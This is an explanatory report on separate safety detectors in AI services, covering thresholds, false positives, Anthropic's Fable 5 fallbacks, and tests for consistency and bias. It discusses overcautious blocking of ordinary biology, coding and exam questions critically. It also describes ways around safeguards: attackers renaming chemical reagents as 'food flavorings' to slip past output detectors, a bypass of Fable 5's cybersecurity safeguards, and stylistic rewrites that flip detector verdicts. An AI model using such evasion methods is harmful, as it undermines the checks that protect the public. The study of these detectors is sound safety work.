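# Refusals triggered by a separate safety detector: consistency, explanation, redirection and appeal

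## How a separate detector declines a request

Many AI services run two automated systems on every question. A language model, called the generating model, writes the answer. A separate system, called a detector, reads the request, the reply or both, and can stop either, which is called a block. Providers also call detectors classifiers, filters, guardrails or monitors, and use them for subjects where an answer could do serious harm, such as weapons, malware and self-harm. A detector refusal is a refusal that the user receives because of a block, and the generating model takes no part in deciding it.

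Detectors are now common. Six of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models have them, according to its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. Amazon and Microsoft attach detectors to the models they host for business customers.

### The parts of the pipeline

The simplest arrangement places one detector before the generating model and another after it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence for Amazon's cloud platform. An input detector checks the request against the policies the customer has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If it finds a violation, the service returns a prepared message and discards the generating model's work. If the request passes, the reply goes to an output detector, which lets it through unchanged, masks sensitive details or replaces it with another prepared message.

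Chat replies usually appear a few words at a time, which complicates the output check. A streaming detector reads the reply as the model writes it, and can scan the text either before or after the user sees it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options. By default, the service holds back each chunk until the detector has scanned it, which slows the reply. In the other mode, it sends chunks immediately and cuts the reply off if the detector flags a problem. NVIDIA's guardrail software has the same setting, and NVIDIA warns that in the faster mode the user has already received everything sent before the block.

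Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) built an output detector that scores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word) and halts it as soon as a score is too high. During their public test, however, a deployment fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the detector had flagged the text.

Agents, meaning models that act through tools such as search engines or databases, need more checkpoints. Microsoft runs detectors on the user's input, the agent's tool calls, the material the tools return, and the final output. A detector can therefore block text that the user neither wrote nor saw.

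Where a detector sits also limits what it can catch. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could tell the generating model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that an output detector reading only the reply would not flag it. The paper introduces an exchange detector, which first reads the request and then rereads it together with the reply as the reply grows. Attackers found about 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against the older pair of detectors, and about 0.009 against the exchange detector.

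### Score, threshold and two kinds of error

A hospital pharmacist might ask at what dose a common painkiller damages the liver. The input detector gives the question a score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely the request is to be harmful under the provider's policy. The detector blocks any request that scores above a threshold set by the provider. If the threshold is 0.50 and the question scores 0.62, the pharmacist receives only a message saying that the service cannot help with this request.

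The provider's policy allows clinical questions, so this is a wrongful block, or false positive. A threshold of 0.70 would have let the question through, but it would also have let through a poisoner's request that scored 0.65, which is a missed harm, or false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the provider needs a detector that gives the pharmacist and the poisoner different scores, which is hard when they type nearly the same words. Some providers also choose to block a band of probably harmless requests, called the safety margin, to miss fewer harmful ones.

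Refusal rates can vary widely between detectors. Sharma and colleagues built a prototype, tuned for robustness, that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. Their later version, which targeted chemical weapons and had recalibrated thresholds and many more rules about harmless content, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Not every product exposes the score. Microsoft has customers pick a severity level, and its detectors flag content at that level and above. The "Low" setting must therefore flag the most content, yet Microsoft's documentation calls it the least restrictive. Testing the setting is more reliable than trusting that description.

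The pharmacist's question about the dose at which a painkiller harms the liver is both clinical and toxicological, and somebody planning an overdose might ask it too. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut those diversions by about 85%, and users should now see far fewer of them when they interpret lab results or ask about symptoms. Health professionals also get more help with clinical tasks, but toxicology questions are still blocked.

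### How a detector learns the rules

Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that names permitted and restricted kinds of content. In their chemical-weapons example, "Listing common medications" is permitted and "Purifying restricted chemicals" is not. A language model without safety training then writes requests across all the categories, along with harmless and harmful replies, and another model removes any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It then trains a language model to classify the labelled examples, adding ordinary harmless text to reduce wrongful blocks. The output detector has a harder task than the input detector because at each token it must predict, from only the part written so far, whether the complete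 reply will be harmful.

The detector may block the pharmacist because its rules are unclear. A rule that permits listing common medications leaves open whether giving a toxic dose of one is allowed, so a detector trained on examples generated from that rule has no clear basis for classifying the question. To reduce wrongful blocks in biology, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to specify in detail which benign uses are allowed, then generated new training data and retrained the detector.

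The next generation, by Cunningham and colleagues, keeps the written rules and changes the machinery. A probe, which is a very small calculation on the generating model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a larger detector. Because a suspicion at this stage leads to a closer look and no refusal, the probe can afford to raise many false alarms; Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the step to escalating a case to a manager. For escalated exchanges the system combines the two results:

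final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × larger detector's score

Both scores are log-odds, a scale on which zero means an even chance of harm. Suppose the pharmacist's question scored +2 on the probe and −3 on the larger detector. The final score would be −0.25, or a probability of about 44%, so the question would be allowed under a 50% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues measured the system in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the service on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

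The idea of running a low-compute screen before a more compute-intensive one is not unique to Anthropic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on Google's Gemini models, traces it to object-detection software from 2001, in which a low-compute layer rejected most of the negatives.

OpenAI has also built detectors that don't need to be trained on examples of each policy. Its gpt-oss-safeguard models, and the internal tool they derive from, read the policy text and reason about whether the content breaks it. This lets OpenAI change a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, but the detectors need more computing power and take longer to run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the models, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still perform better.

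### Why providers keep the detector separate

Generative models refuse many requests on their own, and developers keep improving these refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. These improvements raise the question of why developers would add a separate detector.

The main reason to use a separate detector is robustness. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attacks that participants had devised in their test. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it, so training alone did little to stop determined people. Adding an input detector lowered the success rate to 2%, and adding an output detector as well lowered it to 0.5%. On a separate set of machine-generated jailbreaks, the detectors cut the success rate from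 86% to under 5%.

Developers can also update a separate detector quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way past that model's cybersecurity safeguards, after which the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new detector that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Changing the generating model instead would have meant retesting everything else it does. However, the new detector also flagged harmless coding and debugging work more often.

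A separate detector is also independent of the generating model. A prompt that gets the generating model to comply still has to get past a system trained for one narrow task, and a provider can put the same detector in front of different models. AWS lets customers apply one guardrail to any text or image model on its platform. Probes are less independent because each one works on the activations of a particular model, but they seem to detect different things from external detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of a probe and an external detector than between those of two external detectors.

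A separate detector can also fail while the model keeps running. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and only an error note in the response indicates this. The extra computing a detector needs has become a minor objection. The detectors of 2025 added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, and Anthropic puts the figure for the new system at roughly 1%.

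### Three events that users call a refusal

Anthropic remarks of Fable 5's safety margin that a block looks to the user like "a model refusing to respond". Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three events that can look like this. The table applies them to the pharmacist.

| Event | What stops the request | The pharmacist's version |
|---|---|---|
| Detector refusal | A detector scores the request or reply above the threshold | The input detector blocks the question about the painkiller |
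| Model refusal | The generating model decides to decline and writes the refusal as ordinary text | The model replies that it would rather not discuss toxic doses |
| Input validation | The service rejects input that fails its technical or copyright checks | The pharmacist attaches a file in a format the service does not accept |

They are harder to tell apart from outside than they appear in the table. Claude marks a detector refusal as a successful response and a validation failure as an error, whereas Microsoft returns an error for a blocked prompt too.

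A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the transcript that the application sends with each new turn. After a model refusal, the transcript contains the question and the refusal, so the model can use both to answer a follow-up question. After a detector refusal, it may contain neither. When a Claude detector blocks a request before any output, the response comes back empty, with zero output tokens. Anthropic tells developers to then remove or rephrase the blocked turn, or clear the whole history, because continuing without a reset brings further refusals. If the detector blocks a reply partway through, developers should discard the partial reply. On Amazon's platform, the user sees a prepared message, and if the application saves it in the transcript, the generating model later receives it as if the model had written it.

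So when the pharmacist types "why did you refuse that?", the generating model's context may contain no refusal, or only a stock sentence that gives no reason. Any explanation the model then gives is a guess. This is true even when the detector is a probe that reads the model's own activations, because the probe's result goes to the service rather than to the model. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding detector signals into the model's writing process as future work.

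### How an accurate detector can still refuse badly

Accuracy measures how well a detector sorts requests, but not what happens to the person afterwards. Even a very selective detector stops many people. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service handling a million queries refuses 500, some of them wrongly.

A detector can decline a request for odd reasons. Anthropic's help article *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warned developers that git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that label versions of software, could trip a detector meant for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A programmer who learns only that the request resembled weapons work will not think to check the hashes. A bare "cannot help" is a poor response even when declining may be right, as it may be if the question about the painkiller came from someone planning an overdose.

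Besides accuracy, a detector's refusals can be judged on consistency, explanation, redirection and appeal. Consistency means that similar requests get similar outcomes. The pharmacist's question should get the same result when a colleague rephrases it, asks it in Spanish or asks it again next month. Results could change over time because AWS automatically updates the models behind its guardrails, and it advises customers to keep testing. Explanation means that the pharmacist gets a true and usable account of what stopped the request, and that the application and the generating model have enough information to avoid making one up.

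Redirection means offering the person another way to get what they legitimately need, such as a different model, a narrower question or a human service like a poisons line. Appeal lets the pharmacist dispute the block and get an answer, and lets the provider correct the detector. A detector can have one of these qualities and lack others. For example, one that blocks every pharmacist every time is consistent, even if it offers no explanation or redirection.

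In its help article, Anthropic already offered rough versions of redirection and appeal. Developers could retry on the older Sonnet 4 model, or contact support if they thought a block was wrong. Appeals also help providers find mistaken blocks, since a pharmacist who gives up after being blocked leaves much the same trace in the logs as a poisoner who does.

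## Setting the threshold and counting wrongful blocks

By setting a threshold, a provider decides how many pharmacists to block for each poisoner it stops. That number depends on the detector's accuracy, but even more on how rare poisoners are.

### Why most blocks are wrongful

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It therefore correctly blocks 95 requests, misses five harmful ones, and wrongly blocks about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its blocks are correct.

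The general formula is:

share of blocks that are right = (h × c) ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × w)

h is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the detector catches, and w is the share of harmless requests it blocks. In the table, c is fixed at 95% and w at 0.5%, and only h varies.

| Harmful requests per million | Right blocks | Wrongful blocks | Share of blocks that are right |
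|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. With 100 harmful requests per million, only about 2% of blocks would be correct even if the detector caught every one of those requests. To make half the blocks correct, the provider would have to cut the wrongful-block rate fifty-fold, from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

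So most people who read the refusal message did nothing wrong. In this example, a message accusing its reader of seeking a weapon would be wrong about 98 times in 100. Much better detectors have the same problem. The system in Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged 0.05% of queries, about a tenth of the share flagged in the example. If 100 queries per million were harmful, at least 400 of its 500 blocks per million would still be wrongful.

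A detector can be too imprecise for blocking and still be useful for review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation just after it replies. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, with a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, if 100 of a million conversations were harmful, it would flag 78 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged conversation would be hard to defend, but Anthropic uses the flags for monitoring, and each comes with a priority score for human review. A false alarm then takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user.

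Wrongful blocks are also much easier to measure than missed harm. Reviewers can estimate the share of blocks that were correct by reading a random sample of blocked requests. In the worked example, a sample of 500 would include about nine harmful ones. Among the roughly 995,000 requests the detector passes, only five are harmful, so a reviewer would have to read around 200,000 on average to find one. Providers can instead test for misses with attacks they have written or collected, but real attacks may succeed more or less often.

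### From requests to sessions

Users experience a service in sessions, and a small rate per request grows over a long one. If a detector wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests, and each block is independent of the others, the chance of at least one block in a session of 20 requests is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^20 = 3.9%

Over 100 requests the chance is 18%. This matters most for agents, which may send many requests to finish one job.

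When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In those sessions, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. The rate per request depends heavily on the typical session length, which Anthropic did not give. A 5% session rate corresponds to about 1% of requests if sessions have five requests each, 0.26% if they have 20, and 0.05% if they have 100. The figure also counts correct and wrongful blocks together. It covers detectors for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

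Blocks are also unlikely to be independent of one another. A pharmacist who asks one question about drug toxicity will probably ask several, and a detector that blocks one is likely to block the next. Suppose a detector blocks 40 requests across 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each. Blocks spread at random would affect about 39 sessions, while blocks in runs of ten would affect only four. The share of sessions affected would fall from 3.9% to 0.4%, even though the detector had blocked the same number of requests, including half of those in each of the four sessions.

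An early outside test suggests that Fable 5's blocks were concentrated in this way. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The detector blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
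| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8, tested with the same questions and software, answered all 120. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

With only 15 questions per subject, the exact rates are uncertain. Even zero blocks in the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. But chance cannot explain the gap between biology and econometrics. An average of under 5% doesn't describe what students in either subject would experience, because a biology student could expect a block in nearly every session, while an econometrics student might never see one.

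### The safety margin

The detector blocked the giraffe question because Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries at launch, knowing that many would be harmless, and not because it was poorly trained. That choice set an extremely wide safety margin. In the pharmacist's case, a provider that believes requests become dangerous at a score of 0.70 might set the threshold at 0.50, or at 0.20, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any of its earlier launches.

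The main reason was that Anthropic's assessments found Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. Harmful biology also resembles ordinary research. Scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and a malicious user can describe a dangerous task in the same terms.

Jailbreaks were another reason for the wide margin. Many are narrow and move the boundary only a little. With a wide margin, a user who gets slightly past the detector reaches requests that were probably harmless anyway, and the dangerous ones remain blocked. Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June were of this kind.

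The third consideration was that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would, by Anthropic's estimate, have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. In its developer guide, Anthropic accordingly describes the detectors as tuned first for robustness, which disrupts some harmless technical work.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published a more detailed account of where the margin lies. It divides requests into four categories.

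| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's detectors were meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
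| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis, incident response | Allow it; any blocks are probably false positives |

These categories make wrongful blocks hard to count. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to scan their own company's public servers, and the detector blocks the request as part of the margin. The request was harmless, but the detector worked as intended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 model defines false positives as uses that the detector is not intended to block, which would exclude this one. Elsewhere, Anthropic also uses the term for harmless requests blocked as part of the margin.

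Under the narrower definition, which doesn't count deliberate blocks as false positives, a provider could reduce its false-positive rate without unblocking anybody by declaring more of its blocks deliberate. Anyone evaluating a refusal path should therefore first ask how many harmless requests were blocked in total, which is closer to what users experience, and then how many of those blocks were deliberate.

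### Fable 5's detectors from June to November

Anthropic has changed these detectors several times since the launch, which makes Fable the best-documented case of a provider publicly adjusting a wide margin.

The first change made the detector stricter. The technique that led to the export controls of 12 June prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic checked the report and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The bypass had reached the safety margin but exposed no ability unique to Fable 5.

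Even so, Anthropic trained the stricter detector of 30 June and accepted that it would wrongly flag more routine coding and debugging, though it didn't say how much more. Debugging belongs to the benign category, so the extra false alarms affected people whose work the detector was never meant to stop. In exchange, the detector blocked one way of getting help that other models already gave. Anthropic was also trying to get the model back into use, and the government lifted the export controls the same day. The update probably helped more with that than with preventing harm directly.

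The biology update of 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rewritten rules. After retraining the detector, it checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research.

A provider can cut fallbacks that far by raising the threshold of the same detector, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a detector that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic describes the update as a better detector, and the retraining supports this. But it didn't publish how often harmful requests were missed before and after the update, and "generally" allows for some increase. The 85% drop is also relative to a launch setting that blocked nearly everything in biology, so much of it came from easy cases such as symptoms and lab results.

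In September, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was more capable. It also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly help defenders. It still blocked such searches in compiled programs, where attackers without the source code are more likely to look. According to the system card, the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch despite the wider margin, but they still triggered more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

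Anthropic's test of defensive coding is a useful pattern for other providers. Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many of them each detector blocked. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic also ran a companion test on harmful requests, which helps show whether lower block rates come with missed harm. Fable 5.1's detectors caught everything in Anthropic's set of cyber-harmful examples, whereas Sonnet 5, which blocked less defensive work, missed some harmful searches in compiled programs.

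The most recent figures are for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its chat site, coding tool and Cowork product. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If those two categories account for nearly all blocks, the three percentages imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity.

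That would be a reversal from June, when biology was the worst-affected subject in the outside test and computer security had no blocks. Anthropic's billing guidance is consistent with this reversal, since it lists biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026 and leaves cybersecurity out. The August update explains part of the change. Another possible reason is that the exam questions on computer security tested concepts, while programmers using Fable send it working code, which may be much more likely to trigger the detector. If Anthropic counts only unintended blocks, its biology rate also excludes the many researchers it blocks on purpose.

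### Working out whose refusals they are

All these figures depend on knowing which refusals came from the detector. Users see only that the service declined, and a team that measures "the refusal rate" from chat logs will mix detector refusals with model refusals. The two need different fixes, since a provider can retune a detector's threshold in an afternoon, but an overcautious model may need retraining or new instructions.

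Some detectors replace the model's reply with fixed text. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) count these refusals by exact match with that text, and use a separate judge to find the model's own refusals among the remaining replies.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, show how much the split can matter. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgement its developer specifies, to screen requests to a small open-weight language model by estimating how likely each was to be harmful. They tested it on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to choke an opponent in judo.

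On its own, the language model answered 73.2% of the harmful prompts and refused three of the harmless ones. When Jev blocked every request that scored 0.50 or more, the share of harmful prompts answered fell to 2.4%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose to 27. Jev made 24 of them, and the language model made the same three as before. An engineer who saw only the total and tried to make the language model less cautious could have removed at most three refusals.

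Even the count of three was too high. The researchers identified model refusals by searching for 14 typical phrases, and one of the answers the search flagged was a harmless reply to a question about pineapples joining political parties. The provider can avoid this kind of error when counting the detector's refusals by matching their exact text, since it wrote that text. Model refusals vary in wording, so somebody should check a sample of them by hand.

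Exact matching can miscount blocks. If an application saves the detector's message in the transcript, the generating model might later repeat it, and the count would then attribute the model's refusal to the detector. If a fallback model answers the blocked request, there may be no refusal text to match, and the fallback model can also refuse. The safest method is to count the service's own records of blocks, where it provides them. On Claude, detector refusals come back as successful responses, so counting only error codes would miss them all. None of these methods detects a safeguard that weakens an answer without telling the user.

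In the Jev study, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.765 cut refusals of harmless prompts from 10.8% to 4.0% but raised the share of harmful prompts answered from 2.4% to 4.6%. Almost all of the increase came from the subtler harmful prompts. Jev's average score was 0.98 on AdvBench, a set of blunt requests that made up most of the harmful prompts, so the higher threshold changed little there. On XSTest's own unsafe prompts, which are subtler, the average was 0.87, and the share answered rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. A provider that tested only on blunt requests would conclude that raising the threshold let through almost no additional harmful prompts.

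Changing the threshold cannot fix some mistakes. Jev gave the judo question a score of 0.88, but gave "Where can I find people to shoot?", which XSTest labels unsafe, only 0.78. Any threshold that lets the judo question through also lets the other one through. As a remedy, Cognetti and Krishnamachari let the model answer requests with middling scores and had Jev check each reply before release. Six of the 13 replies this check blocked were safe. When they tuned the designs with and without the check to refuse the same share of harmless prompts, the check brought a small gain, which disappeared on held-out prompts.

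The researchers chose a threshold that kept refusals of harmless prompts within 10% on one part of the data, but it refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the reserved part. A provider should therefore choose the threshold on one sample and measure wrongful refusals on another.

The sample should also resemble real traffic and be large enough to measure the rate of wrongful blocks. XSTest is designed to provoke wrongful blocks, so 24 in 250 is a poor guide to how often Jev would block ordinary users. A sample of 250 ordinary prompts would be too small to measure the 0.5% rate in the worked example, since it would produce only one or two wrongful blocks. At 0.05%, a provider would need 200,000 harmless requests to see about 100 wrongful blocks. Successful appeals also provide evidence, but only about people who complain.

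### How wide the margin should be

In the worked example, the detector makes about 53 wrongful blocks for each correct one. That may be acceptable if a correct block sometimes prevents a mass poisoning and a wrongful one wastes a few minutes of somebody's time. But a provider considering a lower threshold should look at how many wrongful blocks it would add for each extra catch, rather than at the average. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 97 harmful requests instead of 95, and would double the wrongful blocks from 5,000 to 10,000. That is 2,500 more wrongful blocks for each extra catch, and this ratio usually rises as the threshold is lowered further.

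Advocates of wide margins can accept a great many wrongful blocks, because the worst outcomes are so much worse than a blocked question. If helping one weapon-maker is a million times as bad as turning away one student, it makes sense to block a request that has only a one-in-a-million chance of coming from a weapon-maker. But this argument justifies blocking almost anything once the imagined harm is large enough. It also assumes that the block prevents the harm, and a block prevents very little when other models would give the same help, as they did with the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

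The argument from earlier release is more persuasive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi points out that the practical alternative to falling back to Opus in 5% of cases was using Opus all the time. By that comparison, even biologists lost little at launch, since they already had Opus, and everyone else gained a better model. The post also calls on Anthropic to cut the fallback rate to 1% and then 0.1%.

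Wrongful blocks still cause considerable problems. In August Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, the areas where Anthropic sees the greatest potential benefit. In cybersecurity, wrongful blocks can reduce safety, because a defender who cannot get help finding a flaw may leave it for an attacker to find. Blocks disrupt automated work more than conversation. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that a single block can halt a larger job that depends on the blocked request.

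Wide margins may also erode trust, although the evidence for this is weaker than for lost work. A student blocked over a giraffe question has good reason to think that the detector cannot recognise danger, and may try to get around later blocks by rephrasing. If many harmless users do this, the provider will find it harder to distinguish them from attackers.

How long the margin stays wide therefore matters as much as its width. In June, Anthropic did not yet have the detector it would train by August, so it had to choose between a crude margin and a later release. By November it reported less than half as many blocks as with Fable 5.1, with equal robustness. If that is right, most of the blocks two months earlier were unnecessary for the protection it wanted, and users were being blocked because Anthropic had not finished improving the detector. That is reasonable for a few months if the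 provider commits to a review date and publishes both error rates at each update. So far Anthropic has mostly published reductions in blocks without reporting how many harmful requests each new version lets through.

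## Testing whether like requests are treated alike

A detector is consistent if it gives the same outcome to requests that the provider's policy treats as the same. Two detectors with the same rate of wrongful blocks can still treat people very differently. One may block the same few questions every time, so users soon learn what to expect, while the other may occasionally block a much wider range of questions, depending on how people phrase them.

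The policy therefore determines which differences between requests matter. Suppose it allows clinical questions about toxic doses but forbids help with hiding a poisoning. A pharmacist who asks about the toxic dose of "paracetamol" instead of "acetaminophen", another name for the same painkiller, is making the same request, but adding "without a doctor noticing" would make it a different one.

### What can change the outcome

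Small details of wording can trigger a safety detector. The software engineer Addy Osmani lists harmless requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model, including "What is a cell?" and code with a variable named DNA. In it-daily's *False Positives*, developers reported that words such as "security", "hook" and "unsafe" in a prompt or project file could trigger a block or a fallback. Rust programmers doing low-level work cannot easily avoid "unsafe", because it is a keyword in the language.

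The trigger may also be text that the user never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the detectors on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 scan everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Two people can therefore type the same sentence and get different outcomes if one has attached a virology paper. A request that caused one block can also cause another while it stays in the conversation.

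The choice of product matters even when the model is the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, adds instructions and tool descriptions that a plain request to the API (the interface for developers) does not contain. After a block, Anthropic's apps switch to a weaker model by default, whereas API users get no answer unless they have set up a fallback.

Outcomes also change over time as providers update their detectors. Anthropic warned in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its detectors against new threats. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) describes users' complaints that Google's Gemini app suddenly began in late August to block harmless fiction and even a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The release notes mentioned only advances in Google's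 models. Because these are complaints rather than measurements, they cannot show whether the detector changed, or by how much.

### The "hello!" report

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 launched, Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, filed issue #66657 in Claude Code's public bug tracker. His report, quoted in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), said that the detector sent the first message to Opus 4.8 in "essentially every session on my account". He wrote that one of those sessions contained no user input except "hello!" and no repository content, tool calls or file reads. *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), published by Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, puts the number of consecutive sessions at six.

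This is good evidence that a fallback could happen without any suspicious text from the user, but the cause is inferred. According to Hyrax, Famulare concluded that the detector was scoring the fixed text that Claude Code sends with every request: its standing instructions, its tool descriptions, and the names of the data servers the user has connected. One of Famulare's servers was called IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections, and a detector set to block almost all biology could well react to that name.

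*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* also ran its exam questions through Claude Code, and none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics were blocked. Claude Code's standard text alone therefore did not set off the detector in that test. Something particular to Famulare's setup or account probably did, and the server names are the most likely cause. But stored memory or a signal attached to the account could produce the same pattern. In its reply to Claburn, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards were too strict and promised fewer false positives in biology, which neither confirms nor rules out Famulare's explanation.

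To test whether the server names cause the fallback, a tester could send "hello!" from the same account with the servers disconnected, reconnect them under neutral names and send it again, and then repeat the original setup from a different account. If the fallback occurred with the original names but not without them, the names would be the cause.

### Moderation services and identity terms

Researchers have been testing consistency for longer in content moderation, where detectors look for hate speech. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services: OpenAI's, Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's, and Perspective, from Google's sister company Jigsaw.

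In one experiment, researchers replaced the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one in otherwise identical sentences, using 34 identity terms in about 35,000 sentence pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word "gay" raised the hate-speech score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a harmless sentence from 0.30 past a threshold of 0.50. Swaps generally changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, whose scores were already high, so the bias mostly affects people who have said nothing wrong. However, terms for Latin American people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

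The choice of service also made a large difference. In one collection of short posts, OpenAI's service flagged 41% of the harmless ones and Google's flagged 77%. Google's service also flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

These rates date from 2024 and come from deliberately difficult material, half of it hateful, so they are a poor guide to ordinary traffic today. The swapping method is easier to apply elsewhere. For example, someone testing a detector for dangerous chemistry could change "a hospital in Leeds" to "a hospital in Lahore" and check that the outcome stays the same.

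Dialect can make a system more or less likely to flag or refuse a text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews work from 2019 in which detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The bias was already in the human labels used for training. By contrast, *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that language models' own refusals fell to almost zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. A dialect test therefore needs both harmful and harmless requests.

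### Paraphrase and translation

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six openly available detectors on reworded replies. A language model paraphrased each reply and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. A reply counted as a flip if at least one remaining paraphrase changed the detector's label from safe to unsafe or the reverse.

Rewording a reply that a detector had confidently rated safe rarely flipped the verdict. The rate was below 1% for all six detectors, compared with 24% to 83% for replies with middling scores. Blocks that depend on wording should therefore cluster among requests that already score near the threshold. But when the researchers rewrote confidently safe replies as legalese, melodrama, Shakespearean English or pirate talk, between 6% and 49% of the verdicts flipped.

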